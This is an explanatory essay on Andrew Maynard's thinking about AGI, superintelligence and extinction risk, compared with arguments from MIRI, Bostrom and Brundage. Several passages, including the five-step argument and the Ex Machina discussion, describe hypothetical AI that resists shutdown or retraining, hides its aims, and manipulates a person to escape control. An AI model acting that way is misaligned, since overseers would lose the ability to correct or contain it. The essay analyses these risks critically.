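# Andrew Maynard on AGI, superintelligence and existential risk from AI

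## Who Andrew Maynard is and how he thinks about risk

Andrew Maynard is a physicist by training and a professor of Advanced Technology Transitions at Arizona State University (ASU), where he studies how societies adopt powerful new technologies. He spent the first half of his career on airborne particles and the safety of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at close to the scale of atoms. Since at least 2015 he has also written for general readers about whether AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence is coming, whether it could wipe people out, and whether that is the right thing to worry about. His answers rely heavily on an unusual definition of risk that grew out of his earlier work.

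### From aerosols to AI

Maynard earned a physics degree at Birmingham, worked for two years as a management trainee at a water company, and finished a Cambridge doctorate on ultrafine airborne particles in 1992. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Maynard, 2025), he then spent seven years at the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, and five at its American research counterpart, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. From 2005 to 2010 he was chief science adviser to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars in Washington. He then ran the Risk Science Center in the University of Michigan's school of public health, and moved to ASU in August 2015.

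Maynard comes to AI from public health and risk, not machine learning. All the government testimony on his CV concerns nanotechnology, including three hearings before committees of the US House of Representatives between 2006 and 2008. None of the peer-reviewed papers he lists from the past decade has AGI or human extinction in its title. He gives his views on those subjects in essays, talks, books and podcasts, which are easy to follow but sometimes leave his exact position unclear.

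Maynard's blog began in 2007 with nanotechnology, widened to emerging technologies in general, and closed in 2019, according to his *Welcome to the 2020 Science Archive*. He has also written often for the World Economic Forum and for The Conversation, a site where academics address the public. His book *Films from the Future* uses science fiction films to discuss real technologies. Since 2022 he has directed ASU's Future of Being Human initiative, which brings people together to talk about technology and society. ASU's Thunderbird School of Global Management now lists him as a professor. He co-hosts the podcast Modem Futura and writes a Substack newsletter, also named "The Future of Being Human". Most of his recent writing on AI is in the newsletter.

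### The argument he is responding to

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit and one of the oldest groups to warn about advanced AI, uses a more demanding standard. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024, revised December 2025) describes the leading companies' goal as AI general enough to do anything a human can do, from theoretical physics to handling a delicate social situation.

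Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, which could include a future in which people survive but never again govern themselves.

The standard argument that superintelligence poses such a risk has five steps, and MIRI defends a version of it:

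1. Developers build AI at roughly human level, and progress does not stop there. MIRI points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that went in three days from knowing nothing about the board game Go to beating any human player. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and an AI that can improve its own design may get faster at improving it.
2. These systems pursue goals. A machine that can carry a long and difficult project to its end has to steer towards outcomes and find ways round obstacles.
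3. The goals differ from the ones people meant to give it. Developers train an AI's behaviour, they do not write it out line by line, and they have no reliable way to check what the training produced.
4. The systems resist correction. Almost any goal is harder to reach after someone has switched the machine off or retrained it, so a capable system has a reason to prevent both, whatever it is trying to do.
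5. People lose control and cannot win it back from something better than they are at science, business and war.

MIRI concludes that extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, but that governments could still prevent it with a sufficiently aggressive policy response. To show that people outside MIRI share the worry, it points to Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, who has estimated a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years and, on another occasion, put the existential threat above 50%.

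Few people dispute that a superhuman machine with the wrong goals would be dangerous. People disagree about whether superhuman machines are coming soon, and whether their goals will go wrong in a way nobody can fix.

### Risk as a threat to value

People usually estimate a risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity. If one in a thousand workers who breathe a certain dust develops lung disease each year, and ten thousand workers breathe it, a regulator expects ten cases a year and can ask how many a better filter would prevent. The calculation works when people can count the harm and have records from which to estimate the odds. Much of the concern about extinction rests on the same calculation, but with far less data. On Hinton's lower figure, a 10% chance of losing eight billion people comes to an expected 800 million deaths.

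Maynard's complaint is about what the sum leaves out. He made the case for an alternative, "risk innovation", in the journal *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2015 and repeated it elsewhere that year. Maynard (2015), in *For tech innovation to succeed, we need parallel innovation*, began with a pill that Google had announced the previous October, which would send magnetic nanoparticles from the gut into the bloodstream to help people avoid and manage disease. The abstract for his seminar that November, CSPO's *Why we need Risk Innovation* (2015), has the blunter version: many of the tools for assessing such things are "hopelessly outdated". (CSPO is ASU's Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes.)

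Maynard gives his plainest account of risk in *Thinking innovatively about the risks of tech innovation*, published in The Conversation in January 2016. He starts from the usual definition of innovation, creating value that someone will pay for, and treats risk as a threat to value that someone would pay to protect. This includes health, money and jobs, but also professional standing, cultural identity, deeply held beliefs and a sense of one's own worth. By "value" he means particular things that people have and could lose, as distinct from "values" in the sense of moral principles. He includes intangible things for practical as much as ethical reasons, since a developer who ignores them may threaten something that people will fight for, and the product may fail as a result. Speaking of dignity and autonomy in Fronteras Desk's *ASU Experts Weigh The Risks Of Innovation*, he said that "these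 are the things that really motivate people".

The definition covers value that does not exist yet. In *Let's ask a different question*, Maynard (2016) gave the example of self-driving cars, which could eventually prevent tens of thousands of road deaths. Blocking them threatens that future good, while building them may undermine human responsibility, or simply the pleasure of driving. Delay is therefore also a risk, and the definition does not automatically favor caution. With AI, both the people who want to stop and the people who want to hurry can say they are protecting something valuable.

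This definition is so broad that almost anything people care about can go on the list, and it provides no common unit for comparing the entries. Maynard does not claim otherwise. At a 2018 Cambridge conference on catastrophic risk, he argued that the risks and benefits of AI, gene editing and autonomous vehicles often lie beyond conventional frameworks. *Risk innovation*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's summary of the talk, describes the approach as "more a mindset than a methodology".

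### Orphan risks

The mindset comes with tools, which Maynard traced in Arizona State University's *Why Risk Innovation is critical to the futures we aspire to* (2020) to his work with student entrepreneurs at Michigan. The students faced social and political problems that no standard risk course had prepared them for. At ASU, he and his team launched a programme for start-ups in 2017 and renamed it the Risk Innovation Nexus in 2019. Its central idea is the orphan risk, which is hard to quantify and easy to ignore but tends to cause problems later.

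Maynard, Oye and colleagues (2024), in *Successfully Bridging Innovation and Application*, list 18 orphan risks in three domains: social and ethical factors, unintended consequences of emerging technologies, and organisations and systems. They include privacy, loss of agency, social justice and equity, reputation and trust, governance and regulation, "co-opted tech" (technology that people use in ways its makers never intended) and "bad actors" (organisations that give a technology a bad name). The team drew up the list from the problems that technology founders struggle with most, and does not claim it is complete.

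A company fills in the two-page worksheet in an hour or two. It lists what matters to the enterprise, its investors, its customers and the communities around them. It then matches each item to the orphan risks that threaten it, works out how those threats could become obstacles, and chooses its next steps. Arizona State University's *Orphan risks* (2020) gives the example of a firm whose app collects personal data while the rules and norms on data are changing. This one issue raises six orphan risks, including standards, social trends and loss of agency as well as the obvious one, privacy. The worksheet is meant to supplement established methods of risk management.

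There is little evidence so far that it works. Maynard and his co-authors tried a group version in three 90-minute workshops on new ways of preserving cells, organs and organisms, with 17 participants from 16 organisations. Ethics, perception, "black swan" events, regulation and reputation ranked fairly high in all three. They suspect that participants used "black swan" as a catch-all for whatever they could not foresee. The exercise got people to name concerns that an engineering review might have skipped, but the study did not test whether naming them leads to better decisions.

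Extinction easily fits Maynard's definition of risk, since it threatens everything that anyone values, but the toolkit is poorly suited to it. The toolkit helps an enterprise find overlooked threats to its own success, including those that arise when the enterprise threatens what other people value. "Black swan" is about the only category on the list that would cover the end of humanity.

### An illustration: the companion app

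Suppose a company is about to release an AI companion, a chatbot that people talk to as a friend. The company and the figures here are invented.

A conventional assessor looks for harms that can be counted. The company expects a million users. If one user in 50,000 is seriously harmed each year after getting bad advice in a crisis, that is 20 cases a year. If there is a 2% yearly chance of a data breach that would cost $30 million, the expected loss is $600,000 a year. The company adds a prompt that directs distressed users to a helpline, encrypts its logs and buys insurance. Both numbers fall, and the company goes ahead.

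An assessor who follows Maynard starts with the people and asks what each of them has to lose.

| Who | What they value | What threatens it | Orphan risks involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Comfort, privacy, running their own lives | The app nudges them into ever longer conversations; intimate chats leak; an update changes a "friend" overnight | Loss of agency, privacy |
| Families | Closeness, and being the people a relative turns to | A teenager confides in the app and stops confiding at home | Social trends, ethics |
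| The company | Revenue, its good name, freedom to operate | Press stories about dependent users; a new law on companion apps; staff who no longer believe in the product | Reputation and trust, governance and regulation, organisational values and culture |

The assessor would also ask what people would lose if the company shelved the app. Some isolated people would lose a source of comfort, and perhaps a chance to practice talking to others.

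The two methods differ most on the families. The families are not customers, and nothing in their row of the table can be expressed as a number, yet angry parents could put an end to the product. Maynard and his colleagues stress this mechanism, in which a threat to what other people value becomes a threat to the company. A good conventional assessor would have caught some of this, especially emotional dependence. The table does not show whether the company should release the app, or how much comfort for lonely users would justify one family's estrangement.

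### What nanotechnology taught him

Maynard was calling nanotechnology a test case for other emerging technologies long before the current wave of AI. Maynard (2009) argued that proactive research on risk and engagement with the public would decide whether such technologies delivered what they promised. His call for proactive research came after years of work on a technology whose products were reaching shops before anyone knew whether they did harm.

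Carbon nanotubes show how he and his colleagues handled that. Long, thin asbestos fibres that persist in the lungs can cause fatal disease, and some nanotubes are also long, thin and durable. This similarity was reason to test nanotubes without waiting for workers to get sick. In Maynard's most cited paper, a 2008 pilot study, he and his co-authors put nanotubes into the abdominal cavities of mice and found asbestos-like effects.

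Nanotechnology also had an extinction scenario. In *Navigating the risks and benefits of AI*, a 2023 article in The Conversation, Maynard and his ASU colleague Sean Dudley recall "grey goo", the fear that self-replicating nanobots would turn all matter on Earth into copies of themselves. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, gave it prominence in *Wired* magazine. People in the field focused on more tangible questions: health, the environment, ethics, regulation and public trust. Maynard remembers that work as a game of whack-a-mole, with a new problem for every solution. It produced shared standards and partnerships on which the industry could grow. He and Dudley credit this outcome to the range of people involved, many of whom knew little about nanotechnology but understood what it might do to them. They may well be right, though Maynard helped to lead the effort he is praising, and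 there is no way to test what would have happened without it.

In *Is novelty in nanomaterials overrated when it comes to risk?*, Maynard (2014) argued that a material's novelty is a poor guide to its danger, and that it draws attention away from dull hazards that hurt people just as badly. He proposed that researchers start from plausible products, follow them from manufacture to disposal, and separate plausible ways of causing harm from "merely speculative" ones, without waiting for proof. In a later piece on innovation, he wrote that society cannot hold technology back until it understands every risk, and cannot count on continuing to avoid harm from the risks it failed to foresee. He wanted people to anticipate problems early and adapt quickly.

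Maynard's 2014 article was about materials, and it is not obvious how far its advice applies to AI. Nobody had a serious programme to build grey goo, whereas the leading AI companies say openly that they are trying to build AGI. Nanotube researchers also already knew from asbestos what such fibres could do, and they could use mice to study the risk to workers. There is no comparable past disaster to learn from for a machine more capable than any person. If MIRI is right about AI resisting correction, researchers who wait for a plausible product to study could start too late.

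## His judgement of claims about AGI and superintelligence

Maynard has discussed AGI and superintelligence in work ranging from a 2018 book about science fiction films to essays and podcasts in 2025. He treats the arrival of transformative AI as unavoidable and thinks its growth will probably reach a limit. He gives no probability or date for AGI or superintelligence.

### Two films

Two of the twelve films that Maynard discusses in *Films from the Future*, both from 2014, bear directly on superintelligence.

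In *Ex Machina*, Caleb, a young programmer, wins a week at the remote home of Nathan, who runs the search engine company where Caleb works. Nathan asks him to judge whether a robot, Ava, has a mind. Ava gains Caleb's sympathy, then his help in escaping. Before she leaves him locked in the house, Nathan explains that the real test was whether she could use Caleb to get out. Maynard's chapter on the film is titled "AI and the Art of Manipulation", and he has also recorded a reading from it about superintelligence.

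The argument one can draw from the film has three premises: people have weaknesses that others can exploit, a machine can learn those weaknesses by watching how people behave, and the machine has a goal that some person could help it reach. If all three hold, the machine may reach its goal without being cleverer than humanity in general. Ava only has to be good at reading Caleb. The argument doesn't depend on AI improving itself, so someone who thinks runaway superintelligence is fantasy can still accept it.

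The third premise is the easiest to dispute. Ava wants to get out of the house, but a real machine would have to acquire that goal from somewhere, and the film provides no evidence about whether training would produce it.

*Transcendence* is about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which self-improving technology changes the world faster than people can follow. As the AI researcher Will Caster dies, his wife copies his mind into a computer. The copy spreads through the internet, and within a couple of years it is healing the sick with nanotechnology and taking control of them. Opponents of AI try to destroy it. Maynard has recorded a reading from this chapter about Luddism, or resistance to new technology.

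The best-known argument that something like this will really happen comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. As *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) sets it out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Technological progress has been speeding up exponentially, a pattern Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns.
2. The pattern will continue.
3. On that path, AI will "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029.
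4. People will then merge with the machines and by 2045 will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold.

Kurzweil concludes that the singularity is inevitable and coming soon. Maynard doubts one of the premises, that the future can be predicted by extending a rapidly rising curve. He questioned this exponential extrapolation in his chapter on the film and was still making a version of the point in 2025.

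### "Steer the inevitable"

Maynard sounded much less doubtful about the pace of AI in a Washington seminar on 15 December 2023. His slides, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2023), open with the release of ChatGPT a year earlier, and he called ChatGPT "the tip of a very large AI iceberg". According to ASU News' *Professor argues for risk-innovation framework in responsible AI advancement* (2024), he told the audience that "we cannot stop the emergence of transformative AI" and that people could only steer it.

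His main argument there was about time. New technologies have always caused problems, and people have coped by inventing solutions, which works as long as they can produce fixes faster than the damage accumulates. Maynard asked what happens once the consequences arrive much faster than the fixes, as he thought they might with AI. The argument does not depend on superintelligence, only on AI improving faster than institutions can respond.

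"Transformative AI" is a looser term than AGI, and ASU News does not report how he defines it. A technology could transform society without being able to do most intellectual work, so his remark is not a forecast of AGI. He also gives no argument for the claim that transformative AI cannot be stopped. The claim may be true, given how many companies and governments want the technology, but governments have held back other things that scientists could probably have done, such as human reproductive cloning.

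### The AGI claims of 2025

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that his company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Al-Sibai covered the claim in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Figured Out How to Build AGI*. That month Dario Amodei of Anthropic talked about powerful capabilities within two or three years, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away. Barfield (2025) reported in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really ‘coming into view’* that many researchers saw such statements as marketing spin. Altman's claim is particularly hard to check because people have traditionally understood AGI in several ways.

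On 21 January, Maynard and his Modem Futura co-host, the futurist Sean Leahy, discussed AGI and superintelligence and linked to Altman's post (Leahy and Maynard, 2025). A week later, in *Stargate AG-I* (2025), they discussed Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States. A third episode on the subject, "Show Me the Receipts", followed on 12 August. The notes for the two January episodes summarise the conversation without separating the two hosts' opinions, so they don't show what Maynard himself thought of the companies' claims.

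In his newsletter, Maynard judges AI mostly by trying it. The ASU Future of Being Human initiative lists a post he wrote the day after getting access to OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. He was beginning to wonder when scholarship done without AI would look like "an anachronism". He asked Manus, an AI agent, to design, carry out and write up a human subjects study without human participants. He also had Manus build an online course. According to the summary alongside *The Legacy of Early 21st-Century Academia*, he found some glitches but thought the result showed what advanced AI might do "in the very near future". In another post, *Universities need to step up their AGI game*, he takes the prospect of AGI seriously enough to want universities to prepare for it.

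In April 2025 he used OpenAI's Deep Research to produce a report based on *AI 2027*, a scenario published that month in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence within about three years. *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), from the ASU Future of Being Human initiative, examines why traditional ways of governing technology might fail in such a world. According to the title page, OpenAI's software prepared the report and Maynard reviewed and edited it. He evidently thought the scenario worth planning for, but the report is poor evidence of whether he thought it likely, because software drafted the text.

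His clearest statement in his own words came on 29 April 2025 in *The future of being human*, an essay for the Yidan Prize, an education award (Maynard, 2025). He wrote that nobody can yet know what path AI will take. "Most likely, we'll hit the ceiling at some point", he wrote, since innovations usually follow an S-curve, though he allowed that growth might be exponential over the next 10 to 20 years. Later he asked what happens to education when a technology solves problems "faster and better than any one person or group of people". Such a technology would meet many definitions of superintelligence, though he didn't use the word.

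Maynard thinks exponential growth is possible over 10 to 20 years, but he doesn't say how likely it is or whether it would lead to AGI. That makes his view hard to prove wrong, because both a slowdown in 2027 and a decade of explosive growth would fit it.

### What a ceiling does and does not show

An S-curve starts out looking exponential, bends, and flattens as it nears a limit. Bacteria in a dish follow one, doubling until they run short of food. Suppose that some measure of AI ability starts at 1 and initially doubles every year. The table shows what happens with no ceiling, with a ceiling of 1,000 and with a ceiling of 100,000. (With a ceiling *K*, the level after *t* years is *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1) / 2^*t*), the standard formula for such a curve.)

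| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 255 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,014 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 24,681 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 91,294 |

At year 5 an observer could not realistically tell the three apart, because the gap between 31 and 32 is smaller than the error in most measurements of AI. By year 20 they differ by a factor of a thousand. The Alignment Forum's *Technological forecasting* makes the same argument against extrapolation and adds that every real exponential has eventually stopped.

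So Maynard is right that a rising curve does not establish Kurzweil's second premise. But it is equally hard to tell from early data that a ceiling is approaching. Raising the ceiling a hundredfold moves the halfway point only from about year 10 to between years 16 and 17, and we can't tell from the first five years which ceiling applies.

The height of the ceiling matters more than its existence. If human-level performance on this imaginary scale were 300, AI would pass it under both ceilings, at dates no more than about a year apart. The ceiling is reassuring about superintelligence only if there is some reason to think it is near or below the human level, and Maynard doesn't give one in his essay.

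An old reply to the ceiling argument is that one technology takes over when another reaches its limits. A contributor to *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002) accepted that within about twelve years transistors would be a few atoms wide and could shrink no further. That would end Moore's Law as the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, but the contributor expected computing to keep growing exponentially by other means. A series of S-curves, each starting as the last one flattens, can look like a single exponential for a long time. Whether another curve will always follow is an empirical question, and past successes don't guarantee it.

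### A different answer from the same university

In August 2015, the month Maynard moved to ASU, the journal *Futures* published *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) online. It reviews Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that did most to bring the extinction argument to a wide audience. Miles Brundage, later a policy researcher at OpenAI, was then at ASU's Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes. He wrote the review with funding from a programme on responsible innovation, the practice of anticipating a technology's effects and involving the people it affects. Maynard's work on AI comes from much the same intellectual background, but Brundage was more persuaded by Bostrom's argument than Maynard was.

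Brundage thought Bostrom had demolished the idea that people could keep ignoring superintelligence. Bostrom's argument is close to MIRI's and rests partly on the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Brundage accepted that badly managed superintelligence would create catastrophic risks, and he complained about articles that tried to dismiss the worry by listing what current AI could not do. Bostrom had allowed that highly intelligent machines might be decades away, but argued that making them safe might take that long too.

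Brundage was far less convinced about speed. Bostrom treats the rate at which an AI improves as the effort going into improving it divided by the difficulty of further improvement, which he calls "recalcitrance". Suppose an AI stands at level 10, its developers supply 10 units of effort a year, and each unit raises the level by one. The AI goes from 10 to 20 to 30. If it takes over the research and supplies effort equal to its own level, it goes from 10 to 20 to 40 to 80. But if the difficulty rises in step with the level, it cancels out the extra effort and the gain is back to 10 a year. The explosion depends on effort growing faster than difficulty, and nobody in 2015 knew whether it would.

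Brundage discussed the arguments of three critics. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a collection of many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it and no obvious way for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding reliably speeds up a technology. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who has since become one of the best-known people warning about it, suggested that complexity might limit intelligence, so that computers might become as smart as people, with faster access to knowledge, but no smarter. Maynard would need this argument to support his ceiling, although Bengio presented it as a guess.

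Neither Maynard nor Brundage thought explosive growth was certain, but Brundage thought it was a strong enough possibility to justify serious safety research immediately. He also wanted more democratic control of AI whether or not superintelligence arrived, which is close to Maynard's position. I think Brundage's view is stronger, because not knowing how far such growth could go is a reason to prepare for more than one outcome.

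### How fast AI has been improving

In March 2025, a month before Maynard's essay, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and used those times to estimate the length of task each model could complete with a 50% success rate. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would grow from one hour to a little over three hours in a year.

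A language model learns by predicting text, and researchers have found that its prediction errors shrink in a regular way as developers add computing power and data, though each further improvement requires far more of both than the one before. The errors must eventually level off, since no model can predict what is unpredictable in a text. But the length of tasks that models can complete rose steeply over the same years, so diminishing returns on one measure need not appear on another.

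METR's measurements do not refute Maynard's doubt that growth can go on forever, and almost no measurement could. They do count against the idea that AI was already close to its ceiling in early 2025, because growth slows near a limit and METR saw no slowdown in task lengths. In Bostrom's terms, effort had kept ahead of difficulty. But most of that effort came from people and from fast-growing spending on computing power, so the trend up to 2025 cannot settle whether AI that does its own research would improve explosively.

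Finishing longer tasks is also not the same as AGI. METR chose tasks with clear criteria for success, but much intellectual work consists of deciding what the task should be. Anyone who extends the trend to put a date on AGI is still extrapolating, so Maynard's objection applies to them.

Maynard's 2023 question about timescales matters however high the ceiling on AI capability is. If a government needs two years to respond to a new capability, and the length of tasks AI can handle keeps doubling every seven months, AI will be handling tasks about eleven times as long by the time the government's rules take effect.

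## How he weighs extinction risk against present harms

Maynard came close to ranking extinction risk against present harms in his 2021 essay *Artificial intelligence: Friend or foe for building a better future?* The essay describes Bostrom's scenario, in which machines design ever smarter successors that come to see people as irrelevant or in the way. Maynard called a focus on that threat "in itself dangerous", arguing that it makes people lose sight of risks that are more real and much closer, and makes it harder for them to work out how AI could become an asset. He also thought the scenario had more to do with how its proponents see intelligence, motivation and power than with how the technology was developing. He wrote that real AI is mostly about machines that achieve specific goals.

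That last point is weaker than it looks, because the standard argument for extinction risk doesn't depend on the machine having human motives, only on it being very good at achieving a goal, which is roughly what Maynard said developers were building.

His list of nearer risks starts with decisions that people hand to software. Algorithms estimate whether someone is likely to be a criminal or deserves credit, filter job applicants and decide which patients come first. If the developers' biases are in the system and nobody can inspect it, the bias spreads with the product. He also includes physical danger, mentioning the questions then being raised about Tesla's Autopilot. He treats threats to autonomy, dignity and identity, which are harder to count, as orphan risks. He accepts that many of the risks on his list do not threaten human existence, "at least not yet".

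Maynard took manipulation more seriously than any other harm from AI. He wrote that Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking were right to worry about AI but were worried about the wrong thing. He saw one of the greatest threats as some group using AI to impose its vision of the future on everyone else. In the same piece, he imagined a good use for this ability, in which machines that understand people's biases nudge them away from climate catastrophe. He acknowledged the tension and said it would force people to think about who gets to decide what the future looks like.

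This fear does not fit neatly on either side of his division. If one group used AI to impose its vision permanently, that would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

### Reading two reports side by side

By early 2025 the emphasis had changed. The ASU Future of Being Human initiative's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), a post from Maynard's newsletter, compares the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by 96 experts, with *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's statement on AI and human intelligence, which came out the same week. Maynard was publishing AI-drafted text under his own supervision that spring, so it is safer to attribute the post's conclusion to him than its exact wording.

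The safety report covers cyberattacks, misinformation, inequality caused by automation, and loss of control over advanced systems. The Vatican's concerns include the erosion of truth and the dehumanisation of decisions. Its objection to AGI in particular differs in kind from MIRI's, because it would remain even if engineers could prove the machine was safe. In the paragraphs that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, the Vatican warns that people may turn to AI for a meaning and fulfilment that they can find only in God.

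In the post, Maynard argues that AI safety and AI ethics "must evolve together" because each kind of danger worsens the other. AI-generated disinformation starts as a technical problem, but if nobody controls it, people stop trusting that they share a reality, which is the crisis the Vatican fears. His argument could be extended, since a public that cannot agree on facts will also struggle to agree on limits for more powerful systems.

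Maynard declines to rank extinction risk against present harms here. This may not be a change of mind, since in 2021 he was attacking an exclusive focus on superintelligence, which someone can do while still wanting work on both. But his position gives little help to anyone who has to choose between them, such as a foundation with one grant to award. Some work serves both purposes, such as testing whether a model manipulates people. Other work serves one and does almost nothing for the other, such as auditing a hiring tool for bias or studying whether an AI resists being shut down.

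### AI and people's sense of themselves

Since then Maynard has written most about a harm that neither bias audits nor shutdown research would detect. Abbott and Maynard (2025), in *AI and the Art of Being Human*, describe AI as a mirror that changes the person looking into it. Maynard's co-author, Jeffrey Abbott, works with technology start-ups and their investors. ASU News' *Lessons on maintaining your humanity in the world of AI technology* (2025) describes the book as written by AI with their help. They say they spent months on it, using ChatGPT to capture their ideas and sketch a structure, then Claude to draft chapters from detailed plans. They accept responsibility for any errors.

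The book uses invented characters, such as Wei Lin, a fifteen-year-old in Singapore. He draws a hesitant self-portrait, and an AI tool turns it into a confident one. His teacher asks which looks more like how he feels. "The messy one", he says, but he wants to feel like the other. A safety engineer would record no fault, because the software did what he asked, but it also changed his idea of who he ought to be.

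Abbott and Maynard offer a "Mirror Test" for such moments. The user first describes exactly what the AI produced, leaving out their shock at it. The user then asks what the output assumes about them. Some groups supplied far more of the training data than others, so the reflection can be eerily accurate for one person and fail to reflect another. Finally, the user asks what the AI has left out, which for Wei Lin is the feeling of being fifteen and not knowing who he is becoming.

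The stories show how this harm could happen, but they aren't evidence of how often it does. The authors say they chose fiction because real experience with AI is still too new and too poorly documented to guide anyone. In another story, an AI recounts a private childhood memory that its user has never told anyone. The authors warn that AI may not yet be able to do this.

They also ask readers to resist both "doomsday determinism" and "breathless optimism", and to approach AI with curiosity, as a collaborator and not an existential threat. That is reasonable advice for someone using a chatbot, but it doesn't answer MIRI's argument, which is about what companies build, because a user's attitude doesn't change what they build.

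The ASU Future of Being Human initiative's *Artificial intelligence* page lists several of his 2025 posts on related subjects. One is about AI apps that remember conversations and could reveal a user's secrets to other people. Another applies the detective's "motive, means, and opportunity" to manipulation by AI, and a third is about what happens when AIs start to influence who we are. The initiative's *Explore our work with AI* warns that without deeper thought about what makes us human, "we will lose ourselves in the technologies we create", a warning about identity rather than extinction.

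### Responsible innovation

Maynard's practical answer to these risks is responsible innovation. At his 2023 Washington seminar, he described its four parts: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. According to ASU News, he distinguished it from the "responsible AI" that policymakers had begun to discuss, and complained that computer scientists had played too large a role in developing AI without adequately understanding the social consequences.

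A chatbot that remembers its users can illustrate the four parts, though it is not one of his cases. Anticipation means asking before release who else might read the memories, such as a jealous partner who picks up the phone. Reflexivity means that the developers question their own assumptions, perhaps that everyone likes to be remembered. Inclusion means involving people who know the danger at first hand, including some who have left abusive relationships. Responsiveness means turning the feature off by default, or withdrawing it, if the answers are bad enough.

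The main rival is permissionless innovation, the view that new technologies should be allowed by default and problems fixed as they appear. Introducing an interview with the policy researcher Adam Thierer, the venture capital firm a16z presents the American internet as perhaps its best example, since people built on it without waiting for approval and some of their products became household names. The idea gained support in Washington in 2025. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed Vance's speech in Paris that February as a statement of permissionless innovation and a rejection of European-style precaution.

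That year Maynard discussed the idea, and the arguments of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, in *AI and the lure of permissionless innovation*, a post from the ASU Future of Being Human initiative. In the subtitle he asks "What could possibly go wrong" once we remove the guardrails of responsibility, and the post leaves little doubt that he thinks a lot could. Hoffman's position is milder than Thierer's slogan of innovating first and regulating later. According to Arango's summary of *Superagency*, Hoffman's book on AI, he favours cautious regulation, wants AI designed to give people more control over their own lives, and says that innovation and safety support each other. Maynard would accept much of that, and he also agrees that delay harms people.

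The two approaches differ most over what must happen before release. Fixing problems as they appear works well when someone notices the problem quickly, the damage is small at first, and the developer can undo it. Spam more or less met those conditions. A biased hiring tool fails the first, because a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, not the pattern. A gradual change in how teenagers see themselves may fail all three. Extinction would also fail all three if MIRI is right that a capable AI would hide its aims and resist correction. On this point, Maynard and the people most worried about extinction both oppose relying on fixes after release, and he could make more of this agreement.

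Responsible innovation struggles to keep up with fast-moving technology because it takes time to find the people affected and listen to them. Maynard addressed this problem in his keynote at the 2025 Yidan Prize Conference, and the ASU Future of Being Human initiative's *What does responsible innovation mean in an age of accelerating AI?* offers "reflections and provocations" from it. In another of the initiative's posts, *Designing the technological futures we aspire to*, he wants the critical questions asked "before it's too late". He made his most concrete proposal on speed at the 2023 seminar, where he called for "agile regulation", with regulators keeping pace with an industry and learning from the technology as it changed. He did not explain which regulator could do this, or what it should do about a system too dangerous to allow even once.

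### The expected-loss test

It seems that arithmetic could settle whether present harms or extinction should come first. The figures below are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose that AI's present harms will kill 100,000 people over some period, and that there is some chance AI kills all eight billion people over the same period.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths from extinction | Compared with 100,000 deaths from present harms |
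|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 800 times as many |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 80 times as many |
| 1 in 80,000 | 100,000 | The same |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | Less than a tenth |

If the probability of extinction is 1%, that risk far outweighs everything else, but if it is one in a million, present harms come first. Nobody can measure which probability is right, because there is no record of past cases to count.

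Small disagreements about each step also multiply into a large disagreement about the overall risk. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a critique of that year's extinction warnings, breaks the argument into three links: an intelligence explosion, superintelligence, and lethal misalignment, meaning that the machine's goals turn out to be deadly. Someone who gives each link a 1% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, gets a total of one in a million, while someone who gives each link 22% gets about one in a hundred, which is roughly ten thousand times higher. No experiment available today could settle which estimate is closer.

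Still, ranking extinction against present harms takes less precision than this suggests. In this example, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and someone who puts it at 0.1% would both rank extinction first. Only someone who puts it below about one in 80,000 would rank present harms first. Maynard has never given a figure, so the calculation can't show which side of that threshold he is on. If he means that present harms matter more in this sense, his claim depends on the chance of extinction being very small, and his 2021 essay does not show that it is.

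Maynard could reply that risk shouldn't be measured in deaths. Defining risk as a threat to value includes things the table leaves out, such as the applicant's dignity or Wei Lin's sense of himself, and it stops anyone from dismissing a harm because nobody died of it. But extinction would destroy those things too. Without a common unit for comparing harms, the definition expands the list of what counts but doesn't change the ranking.

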